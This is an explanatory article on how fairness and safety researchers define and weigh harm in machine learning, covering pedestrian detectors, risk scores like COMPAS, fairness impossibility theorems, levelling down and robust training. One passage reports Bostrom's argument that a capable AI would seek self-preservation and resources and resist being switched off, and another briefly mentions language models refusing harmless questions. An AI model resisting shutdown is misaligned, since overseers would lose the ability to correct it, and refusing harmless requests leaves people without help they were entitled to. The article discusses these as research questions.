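# Fairness and safety in machine learning: who bears the harm, and which harms count

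## What do fairness researchers and safety researchers mean by harm?

In machine learning, engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out every rule. Employers, hospitals and carmakers use such programs, and so do people who ask chatbots questions. Two research communities study how these systems hurt people. Fairness researchers look at how errors, benefits and burdens fall on different groups. Safety researchers try to prevent accidents and misuse, and many worry most about catastrophes that far more capable systems could cause. Both communities want less harm, but some of their disagreements arise because they count it differently.

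### A detector that misses children

Fairness and safety researchers agree that it is a harm when a self-driving car hits someone. Such a car relies on a pedestrian detector, a program that draws a box around each person it recognises in a camera image. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors popular among researchers on 8,311 street images. Two annotators labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender, and the team calculated a miss rate for each group, which is the share of its pedestrians that a detector failed to find. A pedestrian counted as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

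On average, the eight detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, and every one did worse on children. This is probably because children fill fewer pixels, and detectors perform poorly on small objects.

The images contained 19,524 labelled adults and only 591 children. Weighting the two miss rates by those numbers gives an overall rate of about 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults. If the detectors had missed every child, the overall rate would still have been only about 26%. An engineer who tracks the total number of missed pedestrians therefore has little reason to look at children, because lowering the adult miss rate by 1.3 percentage points would remove as many misses as finding every child. A fairness researcher starts from the two separate rates and asks why the detectors are nearly twice as likely to miss a child as an adult.

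Looking only at the gap between groups can also mislead. CSP, the detector with the smallest gap between children and adults, missed 50.42% of children. Faster R-CNN had a wider gap but missed 26.06% of children, which makes it the better choice for them.

These misses are in still images, and a car that films the same child over several seconds may still brake in time. The paper's original title also calls for caution, because the result for skin tone changed between versions. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often, by 7.52 percentage points. In a later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the average difference is 0.44 points in the other direction and is not statistically significant. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a newer test of pedestrian detectors, still cites earlier evidence of a higher miss rate for darker skin, so the question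 seems unsettled. The evidence for an age gap is much stronger, with a significant difference in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Detectors missed men and women at almost equal rates by day, but at night they missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men.

After a self-driving car detects a pedestrian, it must decide whether to give way. Human drivers are known to yield unequally depending on the pedestrian's race and gender. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) presents a benchmark for the same bias in cars driven by a language model.

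### Risk and its distribution

Engineers mostly speak of risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A hazard, in the same vocabulary, is any event or activity that could cause harm, such as loss of life, injury or social disruption. The definition of risk comes from ordinary product safety. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces it to an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 broke risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them and add up the scenarios:

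$$R = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of scenario $i$ and $s_i$ is its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people scores the same as ten certain deaths, so an event that has never happened can rank above a harm that happens every day. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the probability, which nobody can estimate from past frequency when the event is unprecedented.

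Severity is no easier to define. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and defines each level for ten areas of harm, including physical harm, economic loss, social harm and institutional disruption. This required deciding how large a financial loss is as severe as a given injury. The researchers say they drew on the best rubric they could find.

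None of this settles who bears the risk. Suppose a system affects several groups, with $n_g$ people in group $g$, each of whom faces risk $r_g$. The total is

$$R_{\text{total}} = \sum_g n_g \, r_g$$

and the distribution is the list of the separate values $r_g$. Take 100 people in two groups of 50. If everyone faces a 10% chance of injury, one should expect ten injuries. If one group faces 20% and the other faces none, one should still expect ten. Only a disaggregated evaluation, which reports results for each group as well as the average, can tell the two situations apart.

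People also disagree about which distribution is fair, even in insurance. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) contrasts two principles. Under risk solidarity, everyone shares the risks equally, so men and women should pay the same average premium even if one sex costs the insurer more. Under chance solidarity, people share only bad luck, and each pays in line with their own expected damages. Someone has to choose a principle before statistics can show whether a distribution matches it. An auditor who checks for equal premiums has already chosen risk solidarity, perhaps without noticing.

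### Five kinds of harm

Injury is easy to recognize as harm, but fairness researchers usually study less visible damage. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) define harm as the "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world." They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms they found into five kinds.

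| Kind of harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a social group | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returns pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | Unfair denial of a resource or an opportunity | A hiring system ranks men's résumés above those of other applicants |
| Quality-of-service | A system that works worse for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
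| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, or to a person's control, well-being or privacy | A woman's air conditioning cuts out as she drives, and she learns that a second person, apparently her former partner, has connected to the car's app |
| Societal | Damage to public knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Automated accounts spread propaganda and sway votes |

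Researchers had largely agreed on the terms representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm before this review, and fairness research mostly uses these three. Allocative and quality-of-service harm are easy to confuse. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) distinguishes them by what one measures, which is unequal access to resources for allocative harm and whether the system functions reliably for every group for quality-of-service harm. The two often occur together. If software transcribes an applicant's recorded interview badly because of her accent, she may not get the job.

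The child the detector misses is hard to place in this scheme. A detector that works worse for one group resembles a quality-of-service harm, but researchers generally use that term when a system fails the person using it, and a child crossing the road isn't using the detector. Shelby and colleagues classify collisions under diminished health and well-being, a type of interpersonal harm. They also say that one case can involve several harms and that the boundaries between categories are blurred.

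Shelby and colleagues also use the phrase "loss of agency or control" differently from safety researchers. They mean that a person loses control over something in their own life, for instance when a photo app shows someone at work, unprompted, a picture of their dead mother. In safety research, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a highly capable AI system. None of the five kinds of harm has a sub-type for that. The gap is understandable because the taxonomy comes from a review of what researchers had written about algorithmic systems in the world. The reviewers warn that a taxonomy can draw attention away from harms it leaves out, and that their sources lean towards academic and Eurocentric views.

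### What "safety" and "ethics" cover

The word "safety" has a broad and a narrow sense, and people switch between them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) name both. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. This includes work on the pedestrian detector and on biased hiring software. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.

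Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that researchers often state the broad sense of "AI safety" and then act on the narrow one. The Wikipedia entry they quote begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to the survival or future of humanity. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, openly uses the narrow sense in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), where AI safety is about what happens once AI systems can rival humanity for control. Here "safety research" has the narrow sense unless otherwise stated, and covers misalignment (a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend), misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the broad sense, but the proposal has opponents.

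The broad sense would still exclude some related work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that much writing on AI concerns power, legitimacy and justice for people already harmed. A person refused a loan may deserve an explanation and a way to challenge the decision, even if the explanation prevents no future harm.

Fairness research is one part of AI ethics, which also covers privacy, misinformation, copyright, labour and the environment. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify papers from ten research conferences by title and abstract. Of the 4,226 papers they counted as ethics, 42.1% dealt mainly with fairness and discrimination, and 23.1% with privacy and surveillance. Among the fairness papers, allocative fairness was the largest topic (883 papers), followed by representational harm and social bias (690) and quality of service (205). Classifying abstracts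 with a language model is imprecise, but only a very large error could make fairness the whole of ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists the reduction of ethics to fairness among the oversimplified accounts that persist when the two communities avoid each other.

### Where the two fields came from

Present-day AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney showed that searches for names associated with Black people brought up a greater share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that the error rates of face-analysis software differed by combinations of gender and skin type. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used in health care referred too few Black patients for extra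 help. Two conferences founded in 2018, one on fairness, accountability and transparency and one on AI, ethics and society, became venues for this work. Researchers in the field also drew on critical theory and on science and technology studies, from which many took the view that harm arises as much from the setting in which people build and use a system as from the system itself.

One root of safety research is engineering. Safety engineers list the ways a bridge or reactor could fail, estimate how likely each failure is, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. An influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues took a similar approach in setting an early technical agenda. It focused on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The other root is an older worry about controlling machines, which *Views on AI aren’t binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and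 Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces to mid-twentieth-century control theory.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave that worry its best-known form, and Häggström restates the argument. People can probably, and perhaps soon, build machines far better than humans at the kinds of thinking that bring power. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so such a machine would not necessarily care about human welfare. Nearly any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources, which could set it against people who want to switch it off. Häggström grants that nobody has proved this, but he thinks the literature supports it well enough that ignoring it would be foolish.

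Because of these origins, the two fields rely on different kinds of evidence. Ethics researchers can often point to a product and the people it harmed. Safety researchers who study catastrophes have to argue from theory or from a model's behaviour in tests, because they aim to prevent the event they are studying. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped 3,550 papers and found that ethics work focused on injustice and tangible harms, while safety work focused mostly on anticipating risks from growing capabilities. In the abstracts that Silva and Oduro classified, safety papers tend to name what the model does ("attacks", "outputs"), while ethics papers tend to name who suffers ("groups", "bias"). The contrast in evidence has weakened somewhat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some of the risks that arise with the most capable systems have already led to documented harms,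 while others remain uncertain but could be severe.

### Common ground and conflict

Fairness and safety researchers differ, but they also share many concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both literatures repeatedly raise opaque models, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance as problems. Bristow and colleagues add that people on both sides tend to support many of the same rules, fear that design flaws will be harder to undo later, and think technology companies don't take responsibility seriously enough. Bristow and colleagues also insist that there are more than two camps. Often one repair helps everyone. For example, a detector that gets better at finding small figures would miss fewer people overall and help children most.

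Differing definitions of harm cause trouble when people must make choices, including whose definition to use. Whoever decides what counts as a safety harm also influences which tests researchers build and which failures companies must act on. Silva and Oduro used the narrow definition in their study because it is the one that triggers action under company policies, and by that definition they placed most work on social bias outside safety.

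People must also weigh present harm against future harm. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" don't help much because, as Bristow and colleagues point out, discrimination will persist for a long time and an uncontrolled AI system could do serious damage within a decade. They think the deeper disagreement is about the probability $p$. Most people on the safety side expect that engineers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while most on the ethics side consider the chance of this negligible in the foreseeable future. Two honest people with such different estimates can use the same formula for risk and reach opposite priorities. The two sides now argue publicly over attention and money.

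Tools meant to protect people can also harm them. Platforms use toxicity classifiers to find abusive text, but Shelby and colleagues cite studies in which these classifiers were more likely to mark text as toxic if it mentioned disability or LGBTQ identities. Filtering that text silences some of the people whom abuse hurts most.

Researchers may also have to choose between a lower total of harm and a fairer distribution of it, a choice that Bristow and colleagues connect to moral outlook. They describe safety research as mainly utilitarian because it seeks to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. They describe ethics research as leaning towards egalitarian or prioritarian values, which direct attention to those who carry the heaviest burdens. These are tendencies, and many individuals don't fit them. But an engineer who has one month left to improve the pedestrian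 detector, and could use it to find either 300 more of the adults it misses or 200 more of the children, has to choose between the two aims.

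## Can total harm be kept low and also be shared fairly?

A judge deciding whom to jail before trial faces a choice much like the engineer's. Jailing a dangerous defendant prevents a crime, but if the defendant is harmless, it takes away their freedom needlessly. Judges across the United States now consult risk scores, which are computer estimates of how likely each defendant is to offend if released. A court can use these scores to prevent as many crimes as possible or to spread wrongful detentions evenly across groups, but it usually can't do both with the same scores and the same number of cells.

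### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants. Each defendant gets a risk score of either 0.6 (high) or 0.2 (low). The scores are calibrated, meaning that in both groups, 60 of every 100 people who score 0.6 would offend if released, as would 20 of every 100 who score 0.2. Group A has 200 high-risk people and group B has 500, so the percentage who would offend, called the base rate, is 28% in A and 40% in B. The jail has 700 places.

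The court prevents the most crime by giving those places to the 700 high-risk people. If it released everyone, it should expect 680 offences. Detaining the high-risk group prevents 420 of them and leaves 260. It also means jailing 280 people who would not have offended, 80 from A and 200 from B. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless people treated as dangerous, is 80 out of 720 in A (11%) and 200 out of 600 in B (33%), so a harmless person in B is three times as likely to be jailed as one in A.

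Suppose the court requires equal false positive rates and still fills all 700 places. The best it can do is a rate of 25% in each group, by detaining A's 200 high-risk people, 125 of A's low-risk people and 375 of B's high-risk people.

| | A, everyone at high risk | B, everyone at high risk | A, equal rates | B, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in detention | 200 | 500 | 325 | 375 |
| Wrongful detentions | 80 | 200 | 180 | 150 |
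| False positive rate | 11% | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Offences after release | 160 | 100 | 135 | 175 |

To achieve equality, the court has in effect released 125 people with a risk of 0.6 and detained 125 people with a risk of 0.2 in their place. Each swap adds an average of 0.4 offences and 0.4 wrongful detentions. Over 125 swaps, offences rise by 50, from 260 to 310, and wrongful detentions also rise by 50, from 280 to 330.

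Whether the new rule benefits group B depends on who the victims are. B has 50 fewer wrongful detentions. But if people offend only against members of their own group, B also suffers 75 more offences, while A suffers 25 fewer. Residents of B could reasonably disagree about whether the rule helps them.

### Why unequal base rates cause the conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a commercial risk score, of bias against Black defendants. It found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing regardless of race, because Black and white defendants who received it reoffended at similar rates.

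Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how they fit together with one equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false positive rate and $p$ is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk. The equation follows from counting, so it holds for any yes-or-no classifier. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

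Chouldechova used records of 6,150 Broward County defendants who received scores in 2013 and 2014. The records show that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. If the scores had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

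Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their three conditions were that the scores are calibrated in each group, that people who would offend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who wouldn't offend have the same average score in both groups. A score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

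A short calculation shows where base rates come in. Let $s_1$ be the average score of people who would offend and $s_0$ the average score of people who wouldn't. In a group with calibrated scores, the average score equals the base rate, so

$$p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0 = p, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{s_0}{1-s_1} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $s_0 = 0$ and $s_1 = 1$. In the invented example, the scores are perfectly calibrated and nobody designed them to treat B worse, yet the average score of a harmless person is 0.24 in A and 0.33 in B. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem applies equally to human decision-makers.

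*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends these results to every finite list of fairness criteria, whereas the earlier proofs each dealt with a fixed combination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At any common threshold, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the original proofs' assumption that people behave the same however the classifier treats them.

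It is less clear how much the theorems matter in practice, because they are strictest about exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even coming very close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But a gap of a few percentage points may be tolerable. Chouldechova found that letting PPV differ slightly between the groups allowed a wide range of error rates. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes tests on 18 real-world datasets in which researchers who accepted small disparities found many models that were roughly fair by several criteria at once. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2023 study with a similar finding, and adds that the room for compromise tended to grow as models became more accurate.

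In the invented example, halving the gap in false positive rates leads to 25 more offences, half as many as closing it completely. Real scores usually vary more smoothly, so the first swaps would be between people just above and just below the threshold, whose risks are almost the same, and would add very few offences. Closing the last few points of the gap would add the most.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing which criterion to prioritize based on the decision being made. Equal false positive rates matter for detention, because a false positive means jailing a harmless person. Equal false negative rates may matter more for a screening test that leads to further checks, and a doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs calibration. The same problem arises when language models refuse requests, where a false positive is a harmless question left unanswered.

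### What equality cost in Broward County

The theorems establish that there is a conflict but don't put a price on it. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, tried to estimate one. They first defined the value of a decision rule $d$ as

$$u(d,c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,d(X)\,(p_{Y\mid X} - c)\,\big]$$

Here $X$ is what the court knows about a defendant, $d(X)$ is the probability of detaining that person, and $p_{Y\mid X}$ is their risk of violent crime. The constant $c$ is the harm of one detention, measured in violent crimes. If $c$ is 0.3, jailing ten people does as much harm as three violent crimes. Detaining someone is then worthwhile only if their risk is above 0.3, whatever their race.

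Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that this single threshold gives the highest value. If a court must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates, the best rule generally uses a separate threshold for each group. A Black defendant might then go free while an equally risky white defendant stays in jail. They note that American courts would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, the toughest constitutional test for racial classifications.

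They based the estimates on ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict violent reoffending, without race as an input, and set each rule to detain 30% of defendants. They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, always testing on defendants the model hadn't seen. The crime figures compare crime by released defendants under each rule with crime by those released under a single threshold.

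| Fairness constraint | Meaning | Detainees who would go free under a single threshold | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Equal detention rates for both groups | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

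Ignoring fairness also led to unequal harm. Under the single threshold, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

These estimates are for one county and come from records of people arrested more than a decade ago, so the numbers could be quite different for another population. The later tests on 18 datasets don't resolve this, because they examined whether several fairness criteria can coexist, not how much any one of them increases crime. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates fairness constraints in eight domains and reports several measures for each, because a study with a single measure can hide the trade-off from the people who have to make it.

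A single threshold doesn't guarantee fair treatment either, even with calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%, and he detains anyone with a risk above 30%. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. His scores are calibrated and he applies the same threshold to everyone, yet he detains only Black defendants. An auditor would need to examine how he produced the scores to catch him.

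A court can sometimes reduce both crime and wrongful detention by using a more accurate risk score. The researchers' model ranked defendants by risk slightly better than COMPAS did. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the Pareto frontier, the set of rules where improving one aim means giving up some of the other. A court using a needlessly poor score is not yet on that frontier, and should improve the score before debating the trade-off.

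### Arrests, detention and the choice of costs

All these calculations rely on records of who reoffended, but courts observe arrests rather than offending. Suppose police catch offenders in group B twice as often as offenders in group A. A person in A with a recorded risk of 0.2 then offends as often as a person in B with a recorded risk of 0.4, and some or all of the difference in base rates comes from policing. The "safest" rule would jail too many people from B and too few from A.

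Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that it is smaller for serious crime. They cite Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), who noted that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences was in line with victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. This is a good reply for the outcome but less convincing for the inputs, because prior arrests strongly predict risk and people also get arrested for minor offences. The objection applies more strongly to Chouldechova's base rates, since they aren't limited to violent crime. She points out that American police had recently cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many defendants recorded as harmless may have offended without getting caught.

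Correcting the records is hard. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The usual measures then seemed to indicate parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

An alternative is to equalise detention rates, which an auditor can check without knowing who offended. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, warns that this conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ, and advises examining base rates first. In the invented example, detaining 350 people from each group leaves 320 offences. The false positive rate becomes 28% in A and 23% in B, so harmless people in A are now more likely to be jailed than those in B. The court has overcorrected if the recorded base rates are right, but it may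 have come closer to treating people equally if those rates mostly reflect how the groups are policed.

Another objection is that detention itself does harm. The formula includes this harm through $c$. In the invented example, equal false positive rates leave B with 125 fewer people in jail and, if victims belong to the offender's group, 75 more offences. So B gains only if jailing one person is worse than 0.6 of an offence. But even a high-risk person has only a 0.6 chance of offending, so if detention is that harmful, the court shouldn't detain anyone, and the objection is a better argument for releasing everyone than for equalising the rates.

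Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest raising the threshold for detention, which would free wrongly detained people in every group, or replacing jail with supervision in the community so that mistakes do less harm. Some critics go further and argue that predicting risk is the wrong intervention altogether.

The value of $c$ is also a moral choice, and it strongly affects whom the court should detain. Chouldechova cites estimates that releasing someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. If the ratio is $k$, the court should detain everyone whose risk is above $1/(1+k)$, which is 28% for a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% for a ratio of 15. In the invented example, the court would jail the 700 high-risk people under the low estimate and all 2,000 people under the high one.

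The formula also treats every detention as equally harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that jailing a mother who is her children's only carer arguably does more damage than jailing someone without children. They add that the formula leaves out long-term effects. In lending, for example, favouring minorities who were long denied investment might eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth. A court can't avoid these weaknesses by refusing to choose a number. If it releases people at a risk of 25% and jails them at 35%, it has already set the harm of detention at between 25% and 35% of the harm of the crime it would prevent.

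### Levelling down

Two groups can have equal false positive rates whether those rates are low or high. In the invented example, the court could also have equalised the rates by adding 200 detention places and filling them with low-risk people from A. Wrongful detentions in A would then triple, from 80 to 240, and both groups would have a rate of 33%. There would be 40 fewer offences, but wrongful detentions in B would not fall.

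In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to mean reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Their example is software that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients, meaning that it correctly flags a smaller share of the Black patients who will develop the disease than of the white patients who will. The developers can help Black patients by flagging more of the borderline cases among them, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when the extra false alarms become unacceptable, the only way to close it is to stop flagging some white patients, which will leave more of their cancers untreated without helping any Black patients.

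Common software tools can lead to this outcome, though no developer would choose it on purpose. A developer typically asks for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality constraint. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least when the model was unsure about it. The most accurate way to close a gap is therefore to change borderline predictions in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Closing the gap only by raising the worse-off group would mean overriding predictions that the model is more confident about.

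Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They tested three fairness criteria in Fairlearn, and each time the gap between groups shrank partly because results for the better-off group got worse. Developers usually report only the size of the gap, which hides this loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues grant that a loss for one group may have been unavoidable. But they cite a 2022 study of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most fairness methods reduced the gap while lowering average recall for every group.

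Levelling down has defenders. A strict egalitarian thinks inequality is bad in itself, and so must say that abolishing unequally shared public housing would be an improvement in one respect, though few philosophers care only about equality. A more practical defence is that taking something away from everyone can put pressure on those in power. When opponents sued to stop same-sex couples from marrying in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the state's law was settled. A developer could similarly hold back a model from everyone until it works for everyone. But Jackson, Mississippi, also treated people equally when it closed its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them. The two cases differ in whether the loss was a step towards including people, which can't be determined from the gap between two error rates.

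As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates, such as a minimum recall for every group. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets developers set such minimums, and its documentation gives an example with a minimum recall of 0.7 for each group. Minimum rates remove the incentive to make results worse for the better-off group, but not the drawbacks of raising recall. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) explains that a hospital shouldn't simply send everyone for follow-up tests because hospitals have limited capacity and unnecessary tests can hurt or even kill patients.

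*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that no group ends up worse off than it would be without the fairness rule. Applied to false positive rates in the invented example, this would keep A's rate at 11% and lower B's to 11%. Harmless people in both groups would be at least as well off as before, but the court would detain only about 167 of B's high-risk people. Offences would rise from 260 to 460, creating 200 more victims. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that requiring every group to have the same share of people above a minimum threshold could lower that share in every group.

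### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can also forget about gaps and try to make things as good as possible for whichever group does worst. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, where loss is a numerical measure of error. If group $g$ has $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples and an average loss of $L_g(\theta)$ under model settings $\theta$, ordinary training looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)$$

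Worst-group training looks instead for

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The size of a group affects the first formula but not the second. The second counts only the largest loss, so making a better-off group worse off never helps. Among the pedestrian detectors, Faster R-CNN does best by this standard, despite its wider gap.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested worst-group training on three tasks where a misleading shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so it can do quite well by looking at the background. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A model that got every blond man wrong would lose less than one percentage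 point of average accuracy. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and it can use words such as "never" as a shortcut.

The table compares ordinary training with worst-group training that the researchers stopped early. The numbers are accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
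|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, giving up three points of average accuracy raised the worst group's accuracy by 47 points. That seems a very good trade-off, though these tasks were chosen because they contain a strong shortcut, and the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

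Worst-group training brought no improvement on CelebA when Sagawa and colleagues trained to the end. A large neural network can memorise nearly all of its training images, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves no worst group to help. The failures appear only on new images. Stopping early, or penalising large weights, prevents this memorising, so the network gets some training examples wrong. The training formula then determines which groups those examples come from. With early stopping, ordinary training got only 25.0% right in the worst group on CelebA, and 6.7% on Waterbirds.

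The method needs a group label for every training example, and somebody has to choose both the groups and the loss. *Resource-constrained Fairness* notes that researchers who minimise the worst group's loss usually assume that the only harm is inaccuracy. In the invented example, two people who both want to help the worst-off group could support opposite rules because they chose different losses. If the loss is the false positive rate and the court must fill 700 places, the worst-off group does best under equal rates of 25%. Suppose instead that the loss is total harm to the group, that victims belong to the offender's own group, and that each detention is as bad as 0.4 of an offence. Then B, the worse-off group, suffers harm equal to 300 offences when the court detains everyone at high risk, and 325 under equal rates.

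### Robustness that leaves some classes behind

Engineers who want to make a system safe against attack can create the same kind of inequality. An attacker can sometimes fool an image classifier by changing an image so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on the most damaging small changes they can find:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

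In this formula, $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is a change to the image no bigger than $\epsilon$. The maximum means engineers prepare for the worst attack on each image. But $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all images, so the model may still protect some kinds of image much better than others.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Under attack, an adversarially trained model made errors on 56.4% of images on average, compared with 100% for an ordinary model, but the improvement was very uneven across classes.

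| Error rate | Cats | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 11.3% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 82.7% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures more for cats, and gave them less protection against attacks. This can't be because cats were rare, since CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in every class. Xu and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified case with two classes, one tightly clustered and one spread out. An ordinary classifier already makes more mistakes on the spread-out class. Adversarial training has to leave a margin for the attacker on both sides of the boundary, which has the same effect as moving the two classes closer together. The best boundary then shifts towards the spread-out class, and more of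 its members end up on the wrong side.

Results about cats and cars are indirect evidence about fairness between groups of people. Xu and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition system trained this way might protect some ethnic groups less well than others, but they didn't test such a system. The danger for safety is more immediate, because a traffic-sign recogniser could be hard to fool on average but easy to fool on one particular sign, and an attacker would look for that sign.

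They also tried a remedy, which was to check during training whether each class's error was above the average by more than a set tolerance. If it was, they gave that class more weight and trained it against larger changes. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5% and the average error under attack from 56.4% to 52.7%, but it raised the average error without an attack from 15.5% to 17.0%. On SVHN, another set of images, the average and worst-class errors both fell, with and without an attack.

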